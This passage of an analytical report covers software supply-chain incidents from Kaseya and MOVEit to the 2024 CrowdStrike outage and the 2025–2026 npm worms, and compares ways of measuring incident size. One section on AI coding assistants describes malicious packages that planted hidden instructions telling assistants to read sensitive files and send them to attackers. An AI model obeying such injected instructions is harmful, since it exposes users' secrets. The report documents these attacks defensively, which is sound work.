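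On Friday 2 July 2021, criminals linked to the ransomware group REvil attacked VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. They used flaws that Kaseya had not yet fixed to get past the login check, then used VSA's normal functions to install ransomware on the computers those servers managed. Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, said there was no evidence that anyone had altered the company's code. SolarWinds had sent its customers a tampered program, whereas Kaseya's customers had a genuine one that criminals took over. In both cases, the victims' computers accepted the malicious code because it arrived through a tool the victims relied on.

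The attack passed through two steps, from Kaseya's customers to the businesses they managed:

| | Total | Number hit |
|---|---|---|
| Kaseya's customers | about 35,000 | 50 to 60 |
| Businesses managed by those customers | 800,000 to 1,000,000 | 800 to 1,500 |

ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack* gives the total number of customers, and a company statement quoted by Security Affairs gives the total number of businesses. Channel Futures reports that about 35 of the customers hit were managed service providers. If all 1,500 businesses were clients of these 35, each provider passed the attack on to an average of about 43 clients.

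All these figures came from Kaseya, and outside experts suspected that it had undercounted the victims, according to The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). REvil, which demanded $70 million, claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That would average nearly 670 devices at each of 1,500 businesses, many of which had fewer than 30 employees. REvil almost certainly exaggerated, though Kaseya may have missed some victims.

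Kaseya limited the damage by shutting down access to VSA within an hour of the first warnings. It turned off the servers for its cloud version and told customers to turn off their own. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached anyone using the cloud version. Those customers still lost service, and Kaseya began restoring the cloud servers only on 11 July, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*.

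Unlike spies, ransomware criminals have to reveal themselves to get paid. The first locked computers alerted Kaseya, so the attackers could infect businesses only until the shutdown.

Attacks through service providers predated the Kaseya attack. The Internet Security Alliance describes one in August 2019 that locked data at 22 Texas municipalities, and another that cut off 400 dental practices from their medical records. Kaseya's tool connected dozens of such providers, so criminals could attack them all by exploiting the same flaws.

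### MOVEit, 2023

MOVEit is a program from Progress Software that organisations use to send and receive files. In late May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p exploited a previously unknown flaw that let outsiders send commands to the program's database. The group copied files from hundreds of MOVEit installations and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. Cl0p had encrypted victims' files in earlier attacks, but this time it only stole data.

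One MOVEit installation could hold many firms' data, because companies used it to exchange files with their clients. PBI Research Services, for example, worked for pension and financial firms. When Cl0p took PBI's files, it got data from TIAA, a large American pension provider, which reported that the attack had affected 2.6 million people. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* describes longer chains, in which a victim's vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit. Some colleges lost data through several suppliers at once.

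Cybersecurity Dive found that 84% of the roughly 2,700 known victim organisations lost data through an outside vendor. The other 430 or so lost data directly, which fits the hundreds of installations that Cl0p attacked. Many of the organisations exposed through vendors had probably never heard of MOVEit and could not have patched it.

These chains also made the victims slow to count:

| Date | Known organisations | People |
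|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2023 | 597 | 39.7 million |
| 24 August 2023 | 988 | 59.2 million |
| 1 January 2024 | more than 2,700 | 93.3 million |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million |

Emsisoft, a security company, compiled most of this tally from notifications to American states, company filings, other public statements and Cl0p's own website. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Bert Kondruss, a German IT specialist, reached similar figures. Both counts relied on public disclosures, so their agreement does not show that they are complete.

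The final count of 95,788,491 affected people is approximate. Emsisoft warns that it includes some people more than once because several organisations lost their data, and some victims may never have disclosed a loss. The share of victims in the United States, 79%, may be too high because state notifications were one of the main sources. The ten organisations with the most affected people account for about 58% of the total, led by the government contractor Maximus with 11.3 million.

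Emsisoft also gives a cost of $15.8 billion, but only as an illustration. It multiplied the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per record in a data breach. That average is poorly suited to an incident of this size, because the cost of investigating a theft does not rise in proportion to the number of records stolen.

Progress released a fix on 31 May, four days after the first known theft. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, said many organisations installed it before Cl0p could attack them. Emsisoft thinks Cl0p probably stole data without encrypting it so that it could steal from as many organisations as possible before a fix arrived. Without encryption, victims could also keep using their computers. But as with Heartbleed, a patch could not recover stolen data. Cl0p claimed to have deleted what it took from governments, cities and police, but in July it listed the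 British and Irish communications regulators as victims.

### Reach and realised harm

| | SolarWinds | Kaseya | MOVEit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' aim | Spying | Payment to unlock computers | Payment to keep data private |
| Reach | Up to 18,000 customers | 800 to 1,500 businesses | 2,773 known organisations |
| Realised harm | Secrets stolen from about 100 companies and nine agencies | Locked computers at the businesses reached | Data stolen on up to 95.8 million people |
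| Main limit | The attackers' need for secrecy and the labour of spying | Kaseya's quick shutdown | A quick fix, and no encryption |

SolarWinds reached the most organisations but harmed by far the smallest share of them. MOVEit reached about a sixth as many, but nearly all of them lost data. The Kaseya attackers reached at most one in 500 of the businesses that Kaseya's customers managed, but locked computers at nearly all of those they reached. Of the three incidents, MOVEit harmed the most organisations and SolarWinds the fewest.

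The reasons for the gaps help show how bad a future attack could be. Kaseya and Progress limited the harm by acting quickly, and other suppliers can prepare to do the same. At SolarWinds, the harm was limited mostly because the attackers held back. Forscey and colleagues warn that attackers' motives could change quickly, and a group that wanted to destroy data would have had little reason to stop at 100 victims.

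## The CrowdStrike update outage, 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a trusted supplier that had helped investigate the SolarWinds breach, sent its customers an update that accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The update was for Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of an intrusion. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines lost service.

### A list with one entry too few

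Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, compares activity there with patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers write. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The new type's definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

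The mismatch did no harm until a pattern required the sensor to read the 21st piece. Engineers can put a wildcard, which matches any value, in any field of a pattern, and the sensor then doesn't need to check that field. Every pattern in the company's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, as did the first four patterns that customers received, one in March and three in April.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. A checking program had passed both because it compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the sensor's code. The next time a pattern check ran on a customer's machine, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. The memory just past the end of the list held a number that was not a valid address, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from that address.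 A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

When an ordinary program makes the same mistake, Windows can usually close it and leave the others running, because it keeps each program's memory separate. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware for every program. An error there could have damaged anything, so Windows halts the whole machine. Security companies accept this risk because code in the kernel can watch every new process and file and block malicious ones. CrowdStrike's kernel code also loads early when a computer starts, so that malware cannot get in first. As a result, many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

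CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages but sent pattern files to all customers at once. A new sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that pattern files were configuration data, not code, and that they let the company respond to new attack techniques without releasing a new sensor. A customer that kept its sensors a version behind therefore still received the faulty file, and its machines crashed if they were running February's version or a later one.

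### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only machines that were online during that time could receive it. It was mid-afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, when many office computers were off but servers and hospital systems were running. In *CrowdStrike Disruption*, an article for the Society of Actuaries, Cappelletti (2024) describes finding his computer disabled on Monday morning because he had forgotten to shut it down on Thursday evening.

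Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix the others, because a computer that crashes as it starts cannot download a correction. Someone had to start it in a repair mode and delete the file, and if the disk was encrypted, they usually needed a recovery key first. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to do this on every machine unless they could automate it. Microsoft released a tool on 20 July that ran the repair from a USB stick, as SecurityWeek reported, but someone still had to take the stick to each computer. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about two million hours of work.

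CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure is close to full recovery. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* takes the first figure to mean that 97% of the crashed machines were working again. However, the figure covers all Windows sensors, including any that never received the update. If half of them had crashed, the missing 3% would be 6% of the crashed machines.

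### Why under 1% of Windows machines was enough

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run many critical services. Few people have Falcon on a home computer, but Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) reports that more than half of the 500 largest American companies used CrowdStrike. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, found that this one disrupted 124 of the 499 companies it studied. These included every airline in the study and, according to CIO Dive, three-quarters of the healthcare companies.

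The share of the world's Windows machines that crashed is a poor measure of how exposed a particular industry was. An airline needs several systems, such as check-in, crew scheduling and flight planning, to work at the same time, so it can stop flying even if most of its computers are fine.

Software and IT companies were affected much less. Parametrix says they mostly run Linux on their cloud servers, and the faulty file affected only Windows. It monitors the status reports of more than 6,000 technology companies, of which about 300 report an interruption on a normal workday. On 19 July, 700 did, but some earlier outages at other suppliers had produced more than 1,000 reports. If the cloud companies had crashed too, their customers would have lost service even if they didn't use Falcon. The outage revived an old argument about market concentration, but differences between industries limited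 the damage.

### Disruption at US hospitals

Nobody keeps a central record of computer failures at American hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (JAMA Network Open), Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured them from outside with a system meant for detecting ransomware attacks. The study covered hospitals that use Epic's patient record software.

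The researchers probed the hospitals' internet addresses every three hours. Every two and a half hours, they tested the interfaces that let other programs request patient records. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that answered was at least two standard deviations away from normal, or if its record interface stopped answering. The data ran from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it.

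Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) had a disruption immediately after the update. Address probes alone detected 460 of these, interface tests alone detected 206, and both methods detected the other 93. Interface failures rose from an average of six a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on 19 July. Half of the organisations whose interfaces failed had them working again within about five hours. In the address data, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

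Four researchers then classified the 1,098 failed services by purpose. They judged that 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as fetal monitoring or viewing scans, 169 supported hospital operations, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*). It said the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or Falcon, had not confirmed their findings with any of the hospitals, and had ignored an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service at about the same time.

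The first two objections are fair, and Tully and colleagues acknowledge that a service that does not respond to outside probes may still work inside the hospital. Some of the 759 are probably false alarms. If the counts followed a bell curve, more than 2% of hospitals would cross the two-standard-deviation line by chance in any round of probes. But chance cannot explain a jump from six interface failures to 128.

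The Azure outage is harder to rule out. Parametrix dates it to 18 July, but if it began late that day, it could have continued into the next. It was probably the smaller cause, since 419 technology companies reported interruptions on 18 July, compared with 700 on the day of the CrowdStrike crash.

The study could also have missed hospitals, because equipment behind firewalls was hard to detect. It is good evidence that the outage disrupted several hundred American hospitals, but the exact number is uncertain. It did not measure harm to patients.

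### What the $5.4 billion covers

News reports usually put the cost of the outage at $5.4 billion. This is the insurer Parametrix's estimate of direct losses at the 124 Fortune 500 companies that were disrupted, and it comes from Parametrix's own model rather than the companies' accounts. Healthcare companies lost an estimated $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, but that average covers only the 124 disrupted companies. Average losses by industry ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

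The estimate appeared on 24 July, when Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights. It put the losses of six airlines at about $860 million, an average of $143 million each. Delta later put its own loss at $500 million, which would leave $360 million for the other five, or $72 million each. That is possible, since Delta was hit hardest, but the model may have underestimated airline losses.

Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate excludes Microsoft because of its part in the event. It also omits smaller American companies, foreign companies, public bodies, and the losses of businesses that relied on a disrupted company. Losses of this last kind were substantial in NotPetya. The worldwide cost was therefore probably well above $5.4 billion, but nobody has measured it.

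Insurance covered little of the losses. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500 losses, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated the cost to the whole cyber insurance market at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. Cappelletti cites a much higher preliminary estimate from the rating agency Fitch, in the middle to high single-digit billions of dollars worldwide. If insurers paid the same 10% to 20% of all losses, Fitch's figure would imply total losses of roughly $25 billion to $90 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates.

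Cappelletti explains why many claims would fail. Some cyber policies pay only for malicious acts, and ordinary business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage. Policies that do cover a system failure often exclude the first four to 12 hours, and CrowdStrike published a fix within 12 hours. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer told a federal court it owed nothing because third parties had already compensated the airline in full.

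CrowdStrike itself offered customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1% of Parametrix's estimate.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. According to 2LT, the outage cost the airline $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta.

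Much of the money Delta is seeking depends on a clause in its contract with CrowdStrike. Software contracts usually limit what a supplier owes if its product fails, and CrowdStrike says its limit for Delta is under $10 million, about 2% of the claim. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that the update went out "without staged deployments" and without minimal testing.

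In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue that claim. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she cited Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim and a narrowed fraud claim. Delta must still prove its case, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find it weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars.

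CrowdStrike's own analysis supports Delta's negligence claim, since the company had never tested the sensor with a specific value in field 21 and had no staged release for pattern files. Delta's case is weaker on the size of its loss. Most other airlines recovered from the same faulty update within a few days, and Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help. If the court agrees that Delta's own systems or decisions prolonged the disruption, CrowdStrike may owe far less than $500 million even without a cap on its liability.

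Both companies' suits were still pending in June 2026, when the US Department of Transportation closed its investigation of Delta. The department found that the airline had given passengers prompt refunds and adequate help.

Other plaintiffs have had less success against CrowdStrike. In June 2025, federal judge Robert Pitman dismissed a suit by airline passengers because federal airline law overrode their claims, and the passengers appealed. Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (January 2026) reported that he had also dismissed a suit by shareholders, whose shares had lost 32% of their value in 11 days. He found that they had not made a plausible case that the company meant to deceive them about its testing, but allowed them to try again.

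### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and began testing every new pattern file. It also began releasing the files in stages, as it already did for the sensor. A file now goes to a small group of machines first and moves on to larger groups only if the company sees no crashes, and customers can choose when and where they receive it. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines and the release had paused there for a few hours, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, protection against a new attack now takes longer to reach the last group.

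Moving security software out of the kernel would limit the harm from a faulty pattern file that still got through. The file would be more likely to crash only the security program, although the computer would be unprotected until the program restarted. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could run entirely without kernel code. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of Windows features that let security companies build products to run outside the kernel. Microsoft also developed a way for computers to fetch a repair over the internet when they cannot start, which could spare technicians much of the work they did by hand in 2024.

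These measures apply to Windows and its security products, but other suppliers also send configuration files to all their machines at once. In November 2025 Cloudflare had its worst outage in six years after a small change made a bot-detection file larger than expected. The file spread across Cloudflare's network and crashed its systems, interrupting access to websites for millions of people.

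## Worms in the npm package registry, 2025 to 2026

npm is the main public registry for JavaScript, the language behind most websites. Anyone can publish a package of code there, and a single command installs a package together with everything it depends on. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen CrowdStrike, but programmers who install code from npm usually depend on dozens of people they have never heard of, any of whom can send them an update.

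*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. The average package had fewer than three direct dependencies, but with indirect ones included, anyone who installed it relied on about 79 other packages and on the 39 maintainers who could publish new versions of them. Every package could run a script with the user's permissions during installation, so an attacker who took over any one of the 39 accounts could run code on the user's computer.

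Trust was also highly concentrated. Zimmermann and colleagues defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086 packages, a fifth to a quarter of the registry. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages rose from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018. Twenty maintainers together reached more than half of npm. The researchers chose these twenty by repeatedly adding the account that increased the combined reach most, so a different twenty might have reached more.

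These counts are eight years old. They are also upper limits, because a project can lock its dependencies to particular versions and so ignore a new release, although it then misses security fixes too. OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* gives a partial figure from 2026, reporting that 1,703 packages used keyv, a small data-storage library. If that figure covers only direct users, the total including indirect users is probably much larger.

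Concentration also makes protection easier. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts. They warned that attacks would get worse. In 2018 an attacker had used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of the package eslint-scope, and 347 other packages had a greater reach. The attacker had to take over the account and publish the package by hand.

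### From one maintainer to the next

In September 2025 a worm that became known as Shai-Hulud began publishing infected npm packages automatically. Maintainers can publish with a token, a long password that lets a program act for them. When a maintainer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for this token and used it to release new versions of every package the token gave access to, each containing a copy of the worm. Other maintainers then installed those versions. A popular package gave the worm more chances to reach another maintainer, much as a common web server gave Code Red more targets.

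KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the worm briefly infected at least 25 packages managed by CrowdStrike, 14 months after the company's faulty update. CrowdStrike removed the infected packages, replaced its keys and said that its Falcon sensor did not use the packages.

A second wave came in November. The worm posted what it stole in public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) cites the security company Wiz's count of 400,000 secrets in about 30,000 repositories. More than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December, so removing the infected packages had not ended the danger.

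### Valid proof of origin

A publishing token that sits on a computer for months is easy to steal, so npm lets projects publish through an automated release system instead. The system builds the package from the project's source code and gets short-lived permission to publish it. npm attaches provenance, a signed record of the source code and the process that produced the package. When attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of the popular package axios in March 2026, the missing provenance was the clearest warning sign.

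On 11 May 2026 a new wave got around the provenance check, starting with TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that a mistake in TanStack's setup let an outsider leave files where the project's release system would later pick them up. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved an ordinary change, and the release system ran the attackers' code. The infected packages carried valid provenance because TanStack's own system had published them. The worm then spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others.

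A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attack. On 12 May the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, where anyone could copy it. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) cites a count of 323 infected packages in a further wave on 19 May. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that investigators could no longer identify the attacker by similarities in the code.

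Another large wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August. Likhith (2026) reconstructed it for the security company StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm*. Attackers took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and added the worm to the project's source code. At 09:35 UTC the project's release system published the infected code as keyv 6.0.0. By 10:28 the attackers had released ten more of the maintainer's packages in the same way. All 11 had valid provenance, but Likhith notes that provenance "cannot prove the commit [the change to the source code] was authorized".

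Orion's signature had the same limit. However, Orion's stored source code stayed clean, while ChainDrop's code was in a public repository. Someone raised the alarm 43 minutes after the first release, and npm restored the previous version of keyv after about 100 minutes.

By then the worm was spreading without the attackers' help, using credentials from earlier victims. It had infected another 433 packages by 13:20. Microsoft found that many of the malicious versions had no matching change in the public source code. Comparing releases with the source might have caught those versions, but it would have missed the first 11.

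Infected packages kept working normally while the worm ran in the background. The May version also made cleanup dangerous, because it erased the user's home directory if the owner cancelled the stolen GitHub token. Unit 42 found an installer for a similar token monitor in ChainDrop, but nothing in its sample ever started it.

### AI coding assistants

Programs such as Claude Code use a language model to write and run code on a programmer's computer. They already have permission to read files and run commands, so attackers have used them in several ways.

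In February 2026, attackers published 19 packages with names similar to those of popular tools, including Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* reports that the packages added a malicious source of instructions to the settings of several coding assistants. Hidden text from this source contained instructions to read sensitive files and send their contents to the attackers. The method depended on the language model following those instructions.

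The worms of May and August used a simpler method than fooling a model. Claude Code and the code editor VS Code can run a command automatically when a programmer starts work on a project. The worms added such a command to the project's settings, so someone could be infected by opening a copy of the project without installing any package. Uninstalling the infected package did not remove the command.

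Microsoft and Likhith describe both programs as working infection routes. Unit 42 found that the Claude Code route failed in the sample it analyzed because a file the command needed was missing. Nobody reported how many infections began this way, so these reports are better evidence of what attackers are trying than of how the worm mostly spread.

The February packages also searched for keys to nine AI companies' services. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reports that the August worm looked in 469 places, including the settings of AI tools, compared with 189 for earlier versions. However, Akamai counted more than 1,000 locations in the code released in May, so the growth may partly reflect different ways of counting.

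### Ten environments or two billion downloads

The published figures for ChainDrop depend heavily on what they measure:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Normal monthly downloads of the infected packages | about 2 billion |
| Malicious versions | 1,381 or 2,212 |
| Infected packages | 444 |
| Organisations whose packages the worm infected | more than a dozen |
| Environments where Unit 42 detected the worm | 10 |

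*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the largest figure. The two billion refers to the packages' normal monthly downloads, nearly all of which come from the hijacked maintainer's account. Likhith's weekly figures for the first 11 packages add up to about 515 million downloads, or 2.2 billion a month. The 433 packages that the worm infected by itself seem to have added very little.

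Even as a measure of popularity, the figure is inflated because it counts the same users repeatedly. Antipov (2026) points out in *Опубликованы подробности последствий крупнейшей в 2026 году атаки на открытый код* that one project can use several of these packages. The top three each had about 150 million downloads a week, probably because many projects install them together.

At its normal rate, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in the 100 minutes before npm withdrew the malicious version. Many of those downloads would have been of other versions, since a project that asks for compatible releases of version 5 does not receive version 6. Other infected packages were small updates, which projects are more likely to install automatically, and some of the 433 were still available that evening. The number of computers that ran the worm could be far below 1.5 million, but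 these figures are not enough for a closer estimate.

News reports mixed up the numbers of packages and versions. The security company Aikido counted 444 packages in 1,381 versions, according to ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*, whose headline refers to "thousands" of packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* probably used the number of versions too. The CSA Singapore's government advisory, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), gives a similar number but correctly calls them versions. StepSecurity also found 444 packages but counted 2,212 versions. The worm republished many old versions of the same package, according to SecurityWeek.

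CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) cites Aikido for a higher, unexplained total of at least 868 packages, with almost the same number of versions. The better figure for the first day is 444 because two companies reported it, although the worm was still spreading when StepSecurity published its count.

The number of packages also does not measure how many people or companies the worm harmed. Three publishers' collections, with 141, 78 and 74 packages, made up about two-thirds of the 433. One stolen token with publishing rights to a whole collection could have been enough to infect all of it.

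There is little direct evidence of victims. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments, but it could see only some organisations. It also found 453 public GitHub repositories with the worm's label, all on five accounts, whose owners it called candidate victims. The oldest repository dated from 11 May, so some came from earlier waves. The 30,000 repositories from the 2025 wave may likewise have belonged to far fewer victims.

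In early August, the technology news site BTW Media reported that the number of successful installations and the losses were unknown. The strongest evidence of harm is that the worm republished packages belonging to more than a dozen organisations, so it must have had their credentials. A stolen password for a company's cloud service could cost far more than the cleanup, but the theft might not be discovered for months.

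### Comparison with the Morris worm

The Morris worm of 1988 also moved between accounts that trusted each other, and it infected perhaps 2% to 10% of the internet's 60,000 machines. ChainDrop's 444 packages would have been about 0.06% of the 800,000 that npm held in early 2019, and npm has grown since. But the first 11 packages normally had thousands of times as many weekly downloads as the 1988 internet had machines.

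The Morris worm found and attacked new machines on its own, while the npm worms ran only when someone installed an infected package or opened an infected project. The Morris worm also overloaded the machines it entered, which is how administrators noticed it. Victims of an npm worm that only steals credentials have little reason to look for it.

The response has clearly improved since 1988, when nobody was in charge and some warnings arrived too late. In 2026, StepSecurity's scanners flagged malicious releases within minutes, and npm could withdraw a package for everyone at once, though it could not recall copies already downloaded. Unit 42 warns that a project that locked its dependencies during the attack will keep installing the malicious version from stored copies until someone changes the lockfile.

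Microsoft recommends that programmers set npm to ignore any release younger than a chosen age. A one-day wait would have kept out keyv 6.0.0, and scanners could still have found the worm, because they do not wait for customers to install a package. But the delay also holds back security fixes. Attackers began exploiting React2Shell within two days of its fix, so a project that waited two days for every update would still have been vulnerable when the attacks started, unless someone had made an exception by hand.

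## What different measures of size say about these incidents

ChainDrop was one of the largest incidents on record by downloads, but researchers detected the worm itself in only ten environments. Other incidents are just as hard to rank. Comparing incidents from the 1980s with those from the 2020s is harder still, because the world now has far more computers and a dollar buys less.

### Seven ways to measure size

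The number of machines affected is a good guide to the repair work, especially when someone has to visit each one, but it counts a home computer the same as one of Maersk's domain controllers. The figures for worms come from researchers who record network traffic, while Microsoft supplied the figure for the CrowdStrike outage. Some databases mix units. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2024, chart an "affected count" that combines the number of people whose data leaked with the number of devices that attackers took over.

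Dividing the number of victims by the population at risk, meaning everyone the incident could have reached, corrects for the growth of computing, but the result depends heavily on the population chosen. Suppliers know how many customers they have, but outsiders usually have to estimate.

Insurers need the number of organisations affected, since each may make a claim. A dentist's office and Maersk each count as one. The figures come from suppliers, as with Kaseya, or from public disclosures, as with MOVEit, and they miss victims who do not report being affected.

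Financial losses can be used to compare incidents as different as a hospital locked out of its computers, a stolen file and an idle factory, but the estimates are poor. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, explains that victims and the firms that help them recover have the best cost data but little reason to share it. Companies that do publish costs define them differently. Barbosa and colleagues note that firms rarely report indirect losses, such as permanently lost business. In about 90% of the cases they studied, the firm's stock-market value fell by more than the loss it reported. Some of those falls were probably ordinary share price movements, which can easily exceed a small loss.

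Expressing a loss as a share of world output shows how much it mattered to the economy of its time. The output figures come from national statistics offices and are much more reliable than the loss estimates. A loss that is a tiny share of world output can still be severe for one country.

Researchers measure an incident's speed from recorded traffic or a supplier's timeline. Speed shows whether anyone had time to react, but not how much damage the incident did, since Slammer was the fastest of the worms and erased nothing.

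Harm to people is the hardest to measure because cancelled operations, lost wages and stolen records have no common unit. The available figures come from hospitals, auditors and academics. The CyberPeace Institute records harm as its sources report it and is still developing its own indicators, according to its *Data & Methodology* page. *Cyber Incident Classification*, a survey of national severity scales, found that fewer scales aim to measure effects on the population (17) than effects on essential services (24).

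### The incidents side by side

In this table, a question mark means a weak or disputed figure, and a dash means there is no usable one.

| Incident | Machines | Share of population at risk | Organisations | Money lost | Speed | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000–6,000? | 2%–10% of the internet? | – | $0.1m–$10m? | Overnight | None known |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,104 addresses | Nearly all vulnerable machines | – | $2.6bn? | 14 hours | None known |
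| Slammer, 2003 | 74,856 addresses | Over 90% of vulnerable machines | – | – | 10 minutes | Emergency line in one city lost its terminals |
| Conficker, 2008 | A few million to over 10 million? | – | – | – | – | – |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 2 million exposed after two days | 24%–55% of popular encrypted sites | – | – | First attack after 21 hours | 4.5 million patient records stolen? |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 230,000 | – | – | $4bn–$8bn? | One day | About 19,500 cancelled appointments in England |
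| NotPetya, 2017 | 49,000 at Maersk, no total | – | – | $10bn?, of which $3.3bn–$4.9bn traced | 7 minutes across Maersk | – |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | – | Up to 6% of customers downloaded it | About 100 companies and 9 agencies | – | Months | – |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Over 1 million? (attackers' claim) | At most 0.2% of managed businesses | 800–1,500? | – | Shutdown within an hour of first warnings | – |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Millions or more exposed? | – | – | – | – | – |
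| MOVEit, 2023 | Hundreds of installations | – | 2,773 known | $15.8bn? (illustration) | Fix after 4 days | Data on up to 95.8 million people |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million | Under 1% of Windows machines | 124 of the Fortune 500, no total | $5.4bn? for those 124 | 78 minutes | Disruption at 759 US hospitals? |
| React2Shell, 2025 | 165,000 addresses exposed? | – | Over 60 known | – | Attacks within two days | – |
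| ChainDrop, 2026 | – | Under 0.1% of npm packages | Over a dozen | – | 4 hours | – |

Which incident was largest depends on the measure. CrowdStrike affected the most machines, unless the highest estimates for Conficker are right. MOVEit has the most known victim organisations, but only because nobody counted all of CrowdStrike's or WannaCry's. Slammer spread through its vulnerable population fastest. CrowdStrike's file crashed an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, over 50 times Code Red's peak, and it did not have to spread between victims because it went straight from the supplier to its customers.

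NotPetya had the highest estimated losses of these incidents, leaving aside the illustrative figure for MOVEit, but it almost certainly did not affect the most machines. To match the 8.5 million machines affected in the CrowdStrike incident, it would have had to infect more than 170 companies as badly as Maersk. The Federal Reserve economists found only eight large listed victims outside Ukraine and Russia that they could study.

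### From 6,000 machines to 8.5 million

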